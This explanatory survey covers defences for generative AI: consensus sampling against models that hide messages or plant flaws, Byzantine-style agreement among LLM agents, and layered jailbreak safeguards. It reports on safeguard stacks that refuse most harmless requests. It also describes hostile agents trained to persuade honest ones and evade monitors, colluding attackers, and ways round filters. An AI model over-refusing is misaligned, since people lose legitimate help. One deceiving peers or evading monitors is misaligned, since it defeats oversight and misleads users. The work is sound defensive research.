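Counting votes works poorly for long texts or images, because two good models almost never produce exactly the same output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) instead compares the probabilities that models give to an output. It addresses harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in a picture or a security flaw planted in a long program. But a model that hides a message gives its own output a much higher probability than honest models do.

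The method takes k models, the number s of them that the operator assumes to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. It does not need to know which models are safe. For a given prompt:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
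4. If y is rejected, go back to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe. If they assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 to an output, the ratio is 0.025/0.05, so the method returns it half the time. If a rogue model assigns 0.9 to an output and the other two each assign it 0.001, the ratio is about 0.003.

The safety guarantee holds for every possible set U of unsafe outputs. If q(U) is the probability that the method returns something in U, and p₍₁₎(U) to p₍ₖ₎(U) are the models' own probabilities of doing so, sorted from lowest to highest, then

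$$q(U) \le \frac{R}{s}\Big(p_{(1)}(U) + p_{(2)}(U) + \dots + p_{(s)}(U)\Big)$$

In words, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the probability of returning y is the probability of drawing it times the ratio in step 3. This product equals the average of the s lowest probabilities for y, which cannot be higher than the average probability of y over the s safest models. Summing over the outputs in U and over R rounds gives the bound. If the two safe models each produce an unsafe output one time in a million, ten rounds give a risk of at most ten in a million, however the third model behaves.

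Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, and the models need not be independent. But the bound depends on how safe the s safest models are. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks work on many models at once. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so risk builds up over repeated use.

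### How often consensus sampling abstains

The probability that a round returns something is

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

where p₍ᵢ₎(y) is now the i-th lowest probability for the single output y. The method abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

How large Z is depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common. Take three models again, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2. The third can push the lowest probability for any output down to 0, but the second lowest is always at least as high as the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two lowest is therefore at least half of that, so Z is at least 0.2/2 = 0.1, and the probability of abstention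 is at most 0.9^R:

| Rounds R | Abstention, at most | Risk, as a multiple of the safe models' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 22 | 10% | 22 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 |

A hostile model can bring about this worst case. If the third model were a copy of one of the safe ones, Z would be 0.6, and ten rounds would almost never end in abstention. If it instead gave a probability of 0 to everything the safe models might produce, Z would fall to 0.1 and the method would abstain on 35% of prompts. The attacker can therefore barely weaken integrity but can still do a lot of damage to availability. When half or more of the models are hostile, they can force the method to abstain every time, though the safety bound still holds. Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that abstains less must have a higher worst-case risk multiple.

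They tested the method on images from Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. This was an easy test, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and overlapped completely. Z was therefore about one half, and the formula gives abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are consistent with those rates, given how few prompts there were.

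Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences, such as a preference for one style of punctuation, can add up. The method therefore conflicts with the usual case for diversity, because models trained in different ways are also less likely to share good answers. Models can overlap more on short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For open-ended text, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the output of one small, trusted model, but they have not yet tested this.

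### Removing the abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. It runs the same R rounds but keeps each rejected output and its acceptance ratio. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest ratios. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest total.

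The risk bound gains a second term:

$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, and ρ(U) is the probability that the final selection returns an unsafe output. The proof sets no limit on ρ(U), so the second term is small only if (1 − Z)^R is small. Without abstention, the guarantee depends on the assumptions that most of the models are safe, that they overlap enough, and that the method runs for enough rounds.

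In the three-model example, with a risk of one in a million for each safe model, ten rounds of the original method have a risk of at most 0.001%. For the new version, the bound is 35%, because the 35% of cases that would have ended in abstention now get an answer with no guarantee. It takes 132 rounds to bring the second term below one in a million. If Z were 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would take about 13,800 rounds, and the first term would then have grown to 1.4%. The paper infers from the safe majority that Z is above zero, but this does not follow if the safe models have no outputs in common. Even a positive Z is of little practical use if it is tiny.

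In the paper's simulations, the "safe rate" is the share of prompts answered with an output from a safe model, so an abstention counts against a method in the same way as an unsafe source. The figures for outputs from an unsafe model follow from the safe rate and the abstention rate:

| Condition | Method | Output from a safe model | Output from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
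| Safe majority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version gives many more answers, and a larger share of them comes from safe models. But it also returns about twice as many outputs from unsafe models. It is the better choice when failing to answer is a major problem, but not when a single bad output could do serious damage.

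### When the attacker adds inputs to the stream

The guarantees so far assume the models are already trained. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that learns while under attack. The system receives T inputs one by one. Some come from a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs, and an adversary injects as many others as it likes. For each input, the system answers yes or no, or abstains, and then learns the true label, but never whether the adversary injected the input. All labels, including those of injected inputs, follow one fixed rule from a known class.

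The total error counts wrong answers on both ordinary and injected inputs, but counts abstentions only on ordinary inputs. If abstentions on injected inputs also counted, the adversary could keep injecting hard cases and raise the total error whether the system answered or abstained. Leaving them out makes it possible to study whether a system can refuse strange inputs without refusing ordinary ones. But it also leaves out the work of reviewing the injected inputs, so a system could have a total error near zero while its reviewers are overwhelmed.

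In a simple case, the system works like an ensemble that requires unanimity. Suppose the true rule is "yes if x is at least t", for an unknown t between 0 and 1. The system treats every value of t that fits the labels so far as a voter, and answers only if all of them agree. If it has seen a "no" at 0.3 and a "yes" at 0.7, it abstains between those points and answers correctly everywhere else. Injected inputs cannot widen this gap, because their labels are truthful. A new ordinary input can fall into the gap only if it is closer to t than all earlier ordinary inputs on its side, which becomes rarer as inputs accumulate. The expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is at most about 2 log T for T inputs, or roughly 20 for 10,000 inputs.

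For richer classes, requiring unanimity can make the system abstain far too often, so it has to risk some mistakes. Goel and colleagues prove that a system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs can keep its total error to order d² log T, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For a system without that knowledge, they reached about √T, and only for classes with a VC dimension of 1 and for rules shaped like rectangles.

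Edelman and Goel (2026) show in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that this gap exists. For one class with a VC dimension of 1, no system that lacks the distribution can do better than order √T errors. In their construction, the inputs arrive in about √T blocks, each from a different distribution. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the adversary injects all the others. The system can't tell which block is ordinary, so each abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of counting as an error. Within a block, about one in √T of the possible inputs has the label "yes", and earlier blocks give no clue which one, so answering has a similar chance of error. Over T inputs, either choice leads to about √T errors. A system that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and could abstain on the rest without penalty.

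They also prove new upper bounds for systems that do not know the distribution. One is of order T^(1−1/k) for any class with inference dimension k. This means that among any k inputs, there is always one whose label follows from the labels of the others and from comparisons between them. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, k is 5, which gives T^(4/5), and a more specialised argument improves this to T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the last three rows, a million inputs would give:

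| Knowledge and class of rules | Order of the total error | For a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution known, VC dimension 1 | log T | 14 |
| Distribution unknown, VC dimension 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Distribution unknown, straight line in a plane | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| The same, by the general bound | at most T^(4/5) | 63,000 |

Even 10,000 errors in a million is a rate of 1%, against an adversary who may inject any number of inputs. But these rules are very simple. No one yet knows whether any system can keep the error rate falling for flat boundaries in three or more dimensions without knowing the distribution, and an image classifier works in thousands of dimensions.

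## Language-model agents that must reach agreement

The members of a voting ensemble answer separately, so an attacker who controls one member controls one vote. Language-model agents that work as a group read one another's messages and then revise their answers, so a hostile agent can also change other agents' votes. The formulas for capturing a panel of voters did not include this influence because they held the honest votes fixed. It does not arise in consensus sampling, where no model replies to another.

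*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested whether agents can catch an attack by checking each other's reasoning, using two medical systems whose agents discuss a case before deciding. Across two model families and three sets of medical questions, discussion did not consistently protect the systems against text that an attacker had inserted.

### The consensus game and the debate

In a consensus game, each agent starts with a random number, and the group has to settle on a single one. In every round, the agents see each other's latest numbers and messages, and then each picks a new number. No number is better than another, so the group fails only if it doesn't agree.

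Some models struggle to reach agreement even when every agent is honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran 600 games with no hostile agents. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of one model had 50 rounds to settle on a number that one of them had started with, and they succeeded in only 41.6% of games. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of games and the smaller in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. The larger model's success rate was 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present and 75.4% when they did not, so a warning about attackers can itself make agreement less likely. When the researchers added real hostile agents, the damage was to availability, because groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

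In a debate, agents discuss a question that has a right answer. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' arguments and may change its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the agents choose the final answer by majority vote. Because the question has a right answer, an attacker can also damage integrity by persuading the group to choose a wrong one.

### A trained insider

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested both tasks with three honest agents and one hostile agent, the insider. In the game, the agents had ten rounds to meet at a position between 0 and 20, and the insider tried to keep the honest agents apart. In the debate, they discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and the insider tried to steer the honest majority to a particular wrong option. Like any other agent, the insider could only send messages and state its own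 position or answer. The final decision counted only the honest agents, so all of the damage came from persuasion.

The researchers first trained a small model to imitate the honest agents, using records of earlier discussions. The insider then practised against this imitation and received a reward when the group failed. In the debate, it also used the imitation to predict which of several possible messages would work best. The share of games that ended in agreement was:

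| Insider | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Instructed to prevent agreement, without training | 32.4% |
| Picks random positions | 30.4% |
| Picks the end of the line farthest from the others | 24.4% |
| Trained to choose positions only | 23.2% |
| Trained to choose positions and messages | 14.0% |

In the debate, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier attack left it at 42.8%, and four others left it between 53.5% and 60.1%. In one debate about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all three honest agents had correctly answered 10. The insider then said that the sum was 12 and that the group had reached a consensus on it. One honest agent switched to 12 and repeated the false calculation.

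A monitor that read the finished debates identified the insider in only 13.0% of them, compared with 58.7% under the strongest earlier attack. The monitor was unreliable even without an attack, wrongly accusing an agent in 20.5% of debates.

The experiment's design made the honest agents easier to persuade. All of them ran on a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, and the instructions for one of the three debaters made it "extremely suggestible". The insider still had to persuade at least one of the two neutral debaters to get a majority. Without further training, the insider was also the most effective attack on four of six other models in the game. On one of these, agreement fell from 95.5% to 20.7%. On Gemma-3-12B, agreement fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%, and simpler attacks did about as well.

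Even with 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of attacked games in larger groups ended without agreement, compared with 35% to 48% of games without an attack. The insider's place in the network mattered more than the extra time. An insider that could reach only one other agent did not reduce agreement. When the insider was at the centre of a star network, so that all messages had to pass through the insider, the consensus rate fell to 1.8%.

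### What classical Byzantine agreement guarantees

In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way at all, including lying. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, recall the classical result. If N participants can all message each other reliably and B of them are Byzantine, an algorithm that brings all the honest ones to the same value exists if and only if

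$$N \ge 3B + 1$$

In the standard version of the problem, the algorithm must also ensure that honest participants who all start with the same value keep it.

A group of four with one insider just meets this condition, yet agreement fell to 14%. The theorem still holds, because it shows only that a suitable algorithm exists and assumes that every honest participant follows it exactly. A language model told to cooperate follows no such algorithm, and its next action depends on how persuasive the messages are.

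Persuasion can also increase the effective number of hostile participants, because an honest agent that adopts the insider's claim and argues for it has the same effect on the others as a second insider. With two Byzantine participants, the theorem requires a group of seven instead of four. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that classical methods assume a fixed, known number of faulty participants whose behaviour is deterministic and verifiable. Language models give varying outputs for reasons that are hard to inspect, and an attack can spread from one agent to the next.

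The requirement that honest participants keep a shared starting value also conflicts with the purpose of debate. If three agents start with the same wrong answer, a good argument should lead them to change it. An agent that never changed its answer would be safe from persuasion but would gain nothing from the discussion.

Classical methods can still help when agents only have to agree on a number. Anand and Pappas tested groups of 15 honest agents, for which the theorem allows up to seven hostile ones. In one set of ten trials per condition, the groups agreed 70% of the time with no hostile agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. They then added a filter that discards the B highest and B lowest numbers before an honest agent sees them. If the numbers are 2, 10, 11, 12 and 50 and B is 1, the agent sees only 10, 11 and 12. With this filter, the groups with hostile agents agreed every time.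 The filter also worked when it was set to handle six hostile agents but the group had fewer or none.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the filter and had instructions to push towards the extremes, which it removes. In the example, a hostile agent that proposed 12 would have passed the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker could evade it this way.

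### Filtering messages

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, adapted Byzantine resilience to written answers with CP-WBFT, a method that gives more weight to confident agents. They reported that groups of language models could reach the right answer even when six of seven agents were faulty, far beyond the classical limit. But the faulty agents were weaker models that made ordinary mistakes, and the tests used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. Confidence helps identify correct answers under those conditions, but an attacker can fake it.

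Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested groups of seven agents in which one hostile agent always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with all the agents connected, discussion under CP-WBFT lowered the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%. In their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent ignores the sender's confidence, scores the messages it receives, and discards up to F of those that score below its own answer, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it may have. With SAC, accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

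In networks with enough connections, SAC guarantees that every message an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring message from a reliable agent. But a language model assigns the scores, so a false argument that sounds right can score well. The guarantee limits how unconvincing an accepted message can be, and an agent trained to persuade can easily write messages that meet that standard.

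Ju and colleagues tried versions of all three methods against their insider, along with a new defence based on adversarial training:

| Defence | Game: agreement without insider | Game: agreement with insider | Debate: accuracy without insider | Debate: accuracy with insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 14.0% | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Trimming extreme or unpopular answers | not applied | 23.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
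| CP-WBFT | 71.5% | 13.8% | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | 25.1% | 13.7% | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | not tested | not tested | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Trimming helped the most of the three filters, but it left the debaters' accuracy more than 20 percentage points below normal. CP-WBFT made agreement much more common when there was no insider but did not help when there was one, even though this version measured confidence from the model's token probabilities, which are harder to fake than a stated number. SAC nearly halved the rate of agreement when there was no attack.

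These were adaptations, so the results may not fully apply to the original methods. In the game, for example, SAC removed a suspicious agent's message but left its position visible. The insider had also trained only against undefended groups, and an attacker trained against each filter might do more damage.

### Training the honest agents

For the adversarial training, Ju and colleagues collected moments in debates when an honest agent was under attack and sampled several replies to each. They then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent had given at that point in a debate without the insider. The method does not require the correct answers, because it trains an agent to answer as it would have without the attack.

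This almost restored normal accuracy. It also raised accuracy from 42.8% to 68.1% under the strongest earlier attack, which the agents had not trained on. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, which suggests that the training did not make the agents ignore good arguments too.

However, the insider never trained against the hardened agents, so an adaptive attack might reduce accuracy below 68.8%. The researchers also tested this defence only in the debate.

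### Cooperating attackers and trust-aware voting

Several hostile agents can support each other's claims. *GroupGuard* (2026) studies colluding agents that stage a false consensus. In groups of ten, this attack left accuracy at 57.5%, and the paper's defence raised it to 84.2%.

In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attackers adapt to each other during the discussion. Each attacker reads its allies' latest arguments and either endorses them or, if they seem weak, tries a different one. Each group had three honest agents and two attackers, and all five voted, so the attackers needed to convert only one honest agent to get a majority. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the groups answered correctly 35.7% of the time when the attackers worked independently, 33.3% under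 an attack modelled on *GroupGuard*, and 30.3% when the attackers adapted. The abstract reports a relative drop of 5.34% between the first and last of these figures, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the relative drop is 15%.

The paper's defence, STAR, uses a language model to check every sentence for factual errors after each round and state its confidence in each judgment. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of these confidences over its sentences judged false, so two errors with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 1.3. If the score exceeds a threshold, STAR adds corrections to the agent's message. STAR also excludes suspicious agents from the final vote, a method called trust-aware voting.

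The ablation results, averaged in the same way for the adaptive attack, show how much each part contributes:

| Defence | Correct group answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Trust-aware voting only | 42.5% |
| Corrected messages only | 62.7% |
| Both | 69.6% |

Removing suspected attackers from the vote helped much less than correcting what they had said, because the attackers had persuaded some of the honest agents before the vote.

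Part of STAR's gain may come from the checker's own knowledge, since the checker supplies the claim it judges correct. The defence identified more than 70% of the attackers in every test, but this measure does not count honest agents that the defence flagged by mistake. An attacker who understood the rule might try to make honest agents repeat false statements so that those agents lose their votes. STAR also doubled the number of tokens used per question.

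### Do mixed groups resist better?

If copies of one model fall for the same arguments, a group of different models might be harder to persuade. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested this in groups of three. They took the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at first, and measured how often at least one of those agents had switched to a wrong answer by the end:

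| Copied model and questions | Three honest copies | Two honest copies, one hostile | One honest copy, one different honest model, one hostile copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

In each case, replacing an honest copy with an honest outsider, GPT-OSS-120B, protected correct answers better. This is the most direct evidence for mixed groups, but the benefit may come from the outsider's ability rather than from diversity. GPT-OSS-120B was probably better than Llama at the mathematics problems, since replacing one Llama copy with it raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71% with no attacker present. The figures for mixed groups also include the outsider's own answers, so they partly measure how steady that model is. A comparison with an equally capable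 copy would separate ability from diversity. The hostile agent only had instructions to argue for a wrong answer, so it was a much weaker opponent than a trained insider.

The outsider can also be the attacker. When Nilayam and colleagues made GPT-OSS-120B hostile, the two Llama copies ended with an accuracy of 22%. To judge whether adding an unfamiliar model is worth the risk, they calculate the probability of hostility at which the expected gain and loss cancel out:

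$$q^* = \frac{\text{gain if honest}}{\text{gain if honest} + \text{loss if hostile}}$$

They measure the gain from an honest outsider and the loss from a hostile one by the share of changed answers that are wrong after the first round of discussion. For Llama, an honest outsider lowers this share by 53.9 percentage points and a hostile one raises it by 0.9, so adding the outsider looks worthwhile if the probability that it is hostile is below a q* of 98%. When they use final accuracy instead, the gain is 29 points and the loss is 20, which lowers q* to 59%. A defender choosing among models also has to consider that an attacker may deliberately offer the one that looks most useful.

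Other evidence is less direct. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, found that diverse agents performed substantially better in debates on mathematics problems. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) tested three models separately on the same malicious payloads. Between 13% and 20% got past any one model, but only 1.6% got past all three. If the models had failed independently, less than 1% would have got past all three. The models therefore shared some weaknesses, but together they still gave much better protection than any one alone. The models did not discuss the payloads, so none could persuade another to abandon a correct refusal.

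Ju and colleagues left mixed groups for later work. Their insider did transfer to single-model groups of Llama, Mistral and other Qwen models, which suggests that some of its arguments work across model families. Gemma's resistance suggests that adding the right model could help protect a group.

### Exhausting a chain of agents

In some groups of agents, each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another agent of its choice, until one of them returns the answer to the user. The agents never vote, and none of them sees or controls the whole process. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) tested what one hostile agent can do to such a chain. Each task required combining information held by four agents.

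For agents running on GPT-6.1-sol, the effects of the four attacks on availability, compared with a normal run, were:

| What the hostile agent does | Running time | Input tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 1× | 1× | 91% |
| Passes the task to the least capable agent | 2.7× | 3.7× | 74% |
| Keeps having the task sent back to it | 2.4× | 3.5× | 82% |
| Pads the task with text | 1.3× | 7.7× | 84% |
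| Declares itself the coordinator | 2.7× | 5.8× | 79% |

These figures cover only runs in which the hostile agent received the task, about two thirds of the total. Most answers were still correct, so a user who checked only the answers could miss the attack. Honest agents also did much of the extra processing, since every later agent has to read the padded text.

Giving one agent control of the process creates a different weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a series of hostile leaders can greatly delay a decision. It proposes a leaderless method in which several agents score the answers. This method works as long as most of the evaluators are honest.

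Laws and colleagues keep the chain but make it traceable. Each agent signs its message and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can secretly change or remove a step. This adds negligible computation time. If the user suspects an attack, a language model reads the record and names the culprit. Across 13 kinds of attack on integrity, availability and confidentiality, the hostile agent was among those blamed 98% of the time on average. For four of these attacks, the signatures exposed the tampering during the run but could only narrow the blame to two agents.

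The auditor was told that an attack had taken place, so the test does not show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent after a run that was merely slow. The protocol also assumes that hostile agents do not work together. An audit after the run does not recover the time and tokens already used, but users can set a deadline for each task, after which honest agents refuse to continue it.

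## Layered safeguards for language models

Developers usually combine several safeguards to stop a language model from helping with something harmful. These include filters that check the text of a request, guard models (language models trained to classify requests or answers as harmful), and probes (small classifiers that read the model's internal activations). The safeguards are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse.

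Layered safeguards form an ensemble in which any single layer can block a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, with one filter before the model and one after it. A jailbreak succeeds only if both filters let it through and the answer is harmful.

Overlap between the layers' decisions makes joint failures more common, but when any single layer can refuse a request, it also reduces false refusals. Suppose two layers each refuse 10% of harmless requests. Together they refuse 19% if their decisions are independent, but only 10% if their decisions always coincide.

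Xin and colleagues found that nearly every type of jailbreak they tried could be detected by at least one filter, though they had not adapted the attacks to the filters. Their figures also show that different checks can miss the same attacks. In one test, the guard model Llama Guard flagged 67% of the jailbreak prompts and 81% of the target model's answers to them. If its misses on prompts and answers had been independent, about 6% of attempts would have got past both checks, but 13% did.

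### Three questions about a stack

In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Task overlap:** whether an attacker who makes a separate prompt for each of two safeguards succeeds on the same harmful tasks against both.
- **Same-prompt failure:** how often a single prompt gets past both safeguards.
- **Whole-stack failure:** how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

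Two safeguards that fail on the same tasks may or may not fail on the same prompts, as the invented data below illustrate. For each of four tasks, an attacker writes one prompt against safeguard A and another against safeguard B.

| Task | A fails on its own prompt | B fails on its own prompt | Case 1: do these prompts pass both? | Case 2: do these prompts pass both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
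| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

In both cases, A and B fail on exactly the same tasks, so their failures have a correlation of 1. But in case 1, each safeguard blocks every prompt made for the other, and no prompt gets past both. In case 2, the second safeguard adds no protection.

A stack of safeguards can fail differently from its individual safeguards. An attacker who optimises against safeguards A and B together may find a new prompt that passes both. If A alters the prompt before B receives it, the stack may block a prompt that passes each safeguard alone.

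### What the 2026 experiment found

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training:

- two text filters, one looking for improbable text and the other for unusual tokens
- a guard model with eight billion parameters
- two probes, one on an early layer of the model and one on a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
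- an aggregator, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority on whether to answer

Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that searched for a prompt to defeat a particular safeguard on each of 100 harmful tasks. They ran the full search three times per safeguard, and three times against the model with no safeguard. The unprotected runs provide a baseline, because two runs of the same attack tend to succeed on the same easy tasks even without a safeguard. The correlation between two unprotected runs averaged 0.62.

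Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, five had a correlation above this baseline, the highest by only 0.026. The three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the 95% interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair from two unprotected runs. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.01 to 0.11, but the guard model blocked almost everything, which left few failures to correlate.

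Much of the correlation came from the tasks. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation averaged 0.585. Adjusting for how often the attack succeeded on each task without a safeguard lowered the average to 0.171.

A correlation of 0.62 does not show that the safeguards are either redundant or independent. A safeguard is redundant if it blocks nothing that the others let through, but two runs with no safeguards reach the same correlation. The prompts also differed between safeguards, so a pair with this correlation could still resemble case 1. Independence is not shown either, because 0.62 is far from zero. The experiment could not distinguish a weakness that two safeguards share from tasks that are easy for the attacker.

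To measure how often safeguards fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 of the attack prompts to every safeguard. One text filter and the early probe blocked none of them, the other text filter blocked seven, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. The failures of the two safeguards that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1, but they also matched those of the unprotected model perfectly, which shows that the two agreed because neither had any effect. Without that comparison, the correlation could have looked like a deep weakness common to both mechanisms.

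Attacks on assembled stacks succeeded at these rates, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. The predicted rate is the share of tasks on which every layer had failed when attacked separately.

| Stack | Best layer alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Two text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

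The six-layer stack was better than its best single layer, but by less than half of the predicted gain. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance in the attack may also explain part of it. If two unprotected runs each succeed on 74% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a success rate of 67% for two layers that do nothing, when the true rate is 74%. This 7-point difference is close to the gap for the two pairs in the table.

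The guard model provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, but its effectiveness depended on the type of attack. The first type succeeded against the guard model on 3% of attempts, while a second type succeeded on 19% with about a thirtieth of the search effort.

### Harmless requests that a stack refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the safeguards on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful tasks:

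| Safeguards | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Either text filter | 8 |
| Early probe | 15 |
| Aggregator | 20 |
| Guard model | 26 |
| Middle probe | 26 |
| Cautious system prompt | 39 |
| All seven, predicted from single layers | 60 |
| All seven, measured | 83 |

Under a veto, the stack should refuse every request that at least one layer refuses, which gives a predicted refusal rate of 0.60. The stack refused all of those requests and another 23 that no single layer had refused, for a measured rate of 0.83. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the predicted rate was 0.90, and the stack refused all but two.

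The prediction treats each layer as an independent gate, but the system prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers. The system prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator gives it altered copies of the question. The model might answer the original question with the cautious system prompt, and a copy with a few scrambled letters without it, but refuse the scrambled copy when the prompt is present. If it refuses most of the copies, the aggregator returns a refusal. The gap remained when Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model, with 56 refusals predicted and 82 measured, so the guard model cannot be the main cause.

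If the layers had refused independently, the expected rate would have been 0.81. This is close to the measured 0.83, but only because two effects worked in opposite directions. The layers' separate refusals overlapped heavily, so they covered only 60 requests, and the interactions between layers added more refusals than the overlap removed.

A threshold set for one kind of request can also fail on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle probe to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of these harmless counterparts.

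A repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, was less informative. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15% of tasks, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. The unprotected model refused half of the harmless requests, and the full stack refused all of them. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards. The study tested only one set of seven safeguards, in one order, against single-message attacks.

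### Evidence from newer systems

A stack of safeguards can still let a model answer most borderline requests. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defences, selecting them partly for how well they preserved ordinary answers. Their largest recommended stack, with six safeguards, reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and refused 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts. Two input guards alone reduced attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%, and refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts on each model. Without safeguards, neither model refused any of these prompts.

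Luo and Han's results on older models show that a safeguard that works well alone can add little to others. One output guard reduced attack success by 67% alone, but adding it to two other safeguards raised their combined reduction only from 83.7% to 86.7%. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked on unprotected models, so the figures do not show what an attacker could achieve by optimising against a whole stack of safeguards.

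Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured same-input failures directly in systems that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The checks were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language-model judges. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, the miss rates were:

| Pair | Alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
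| Rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such figures into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}}$$

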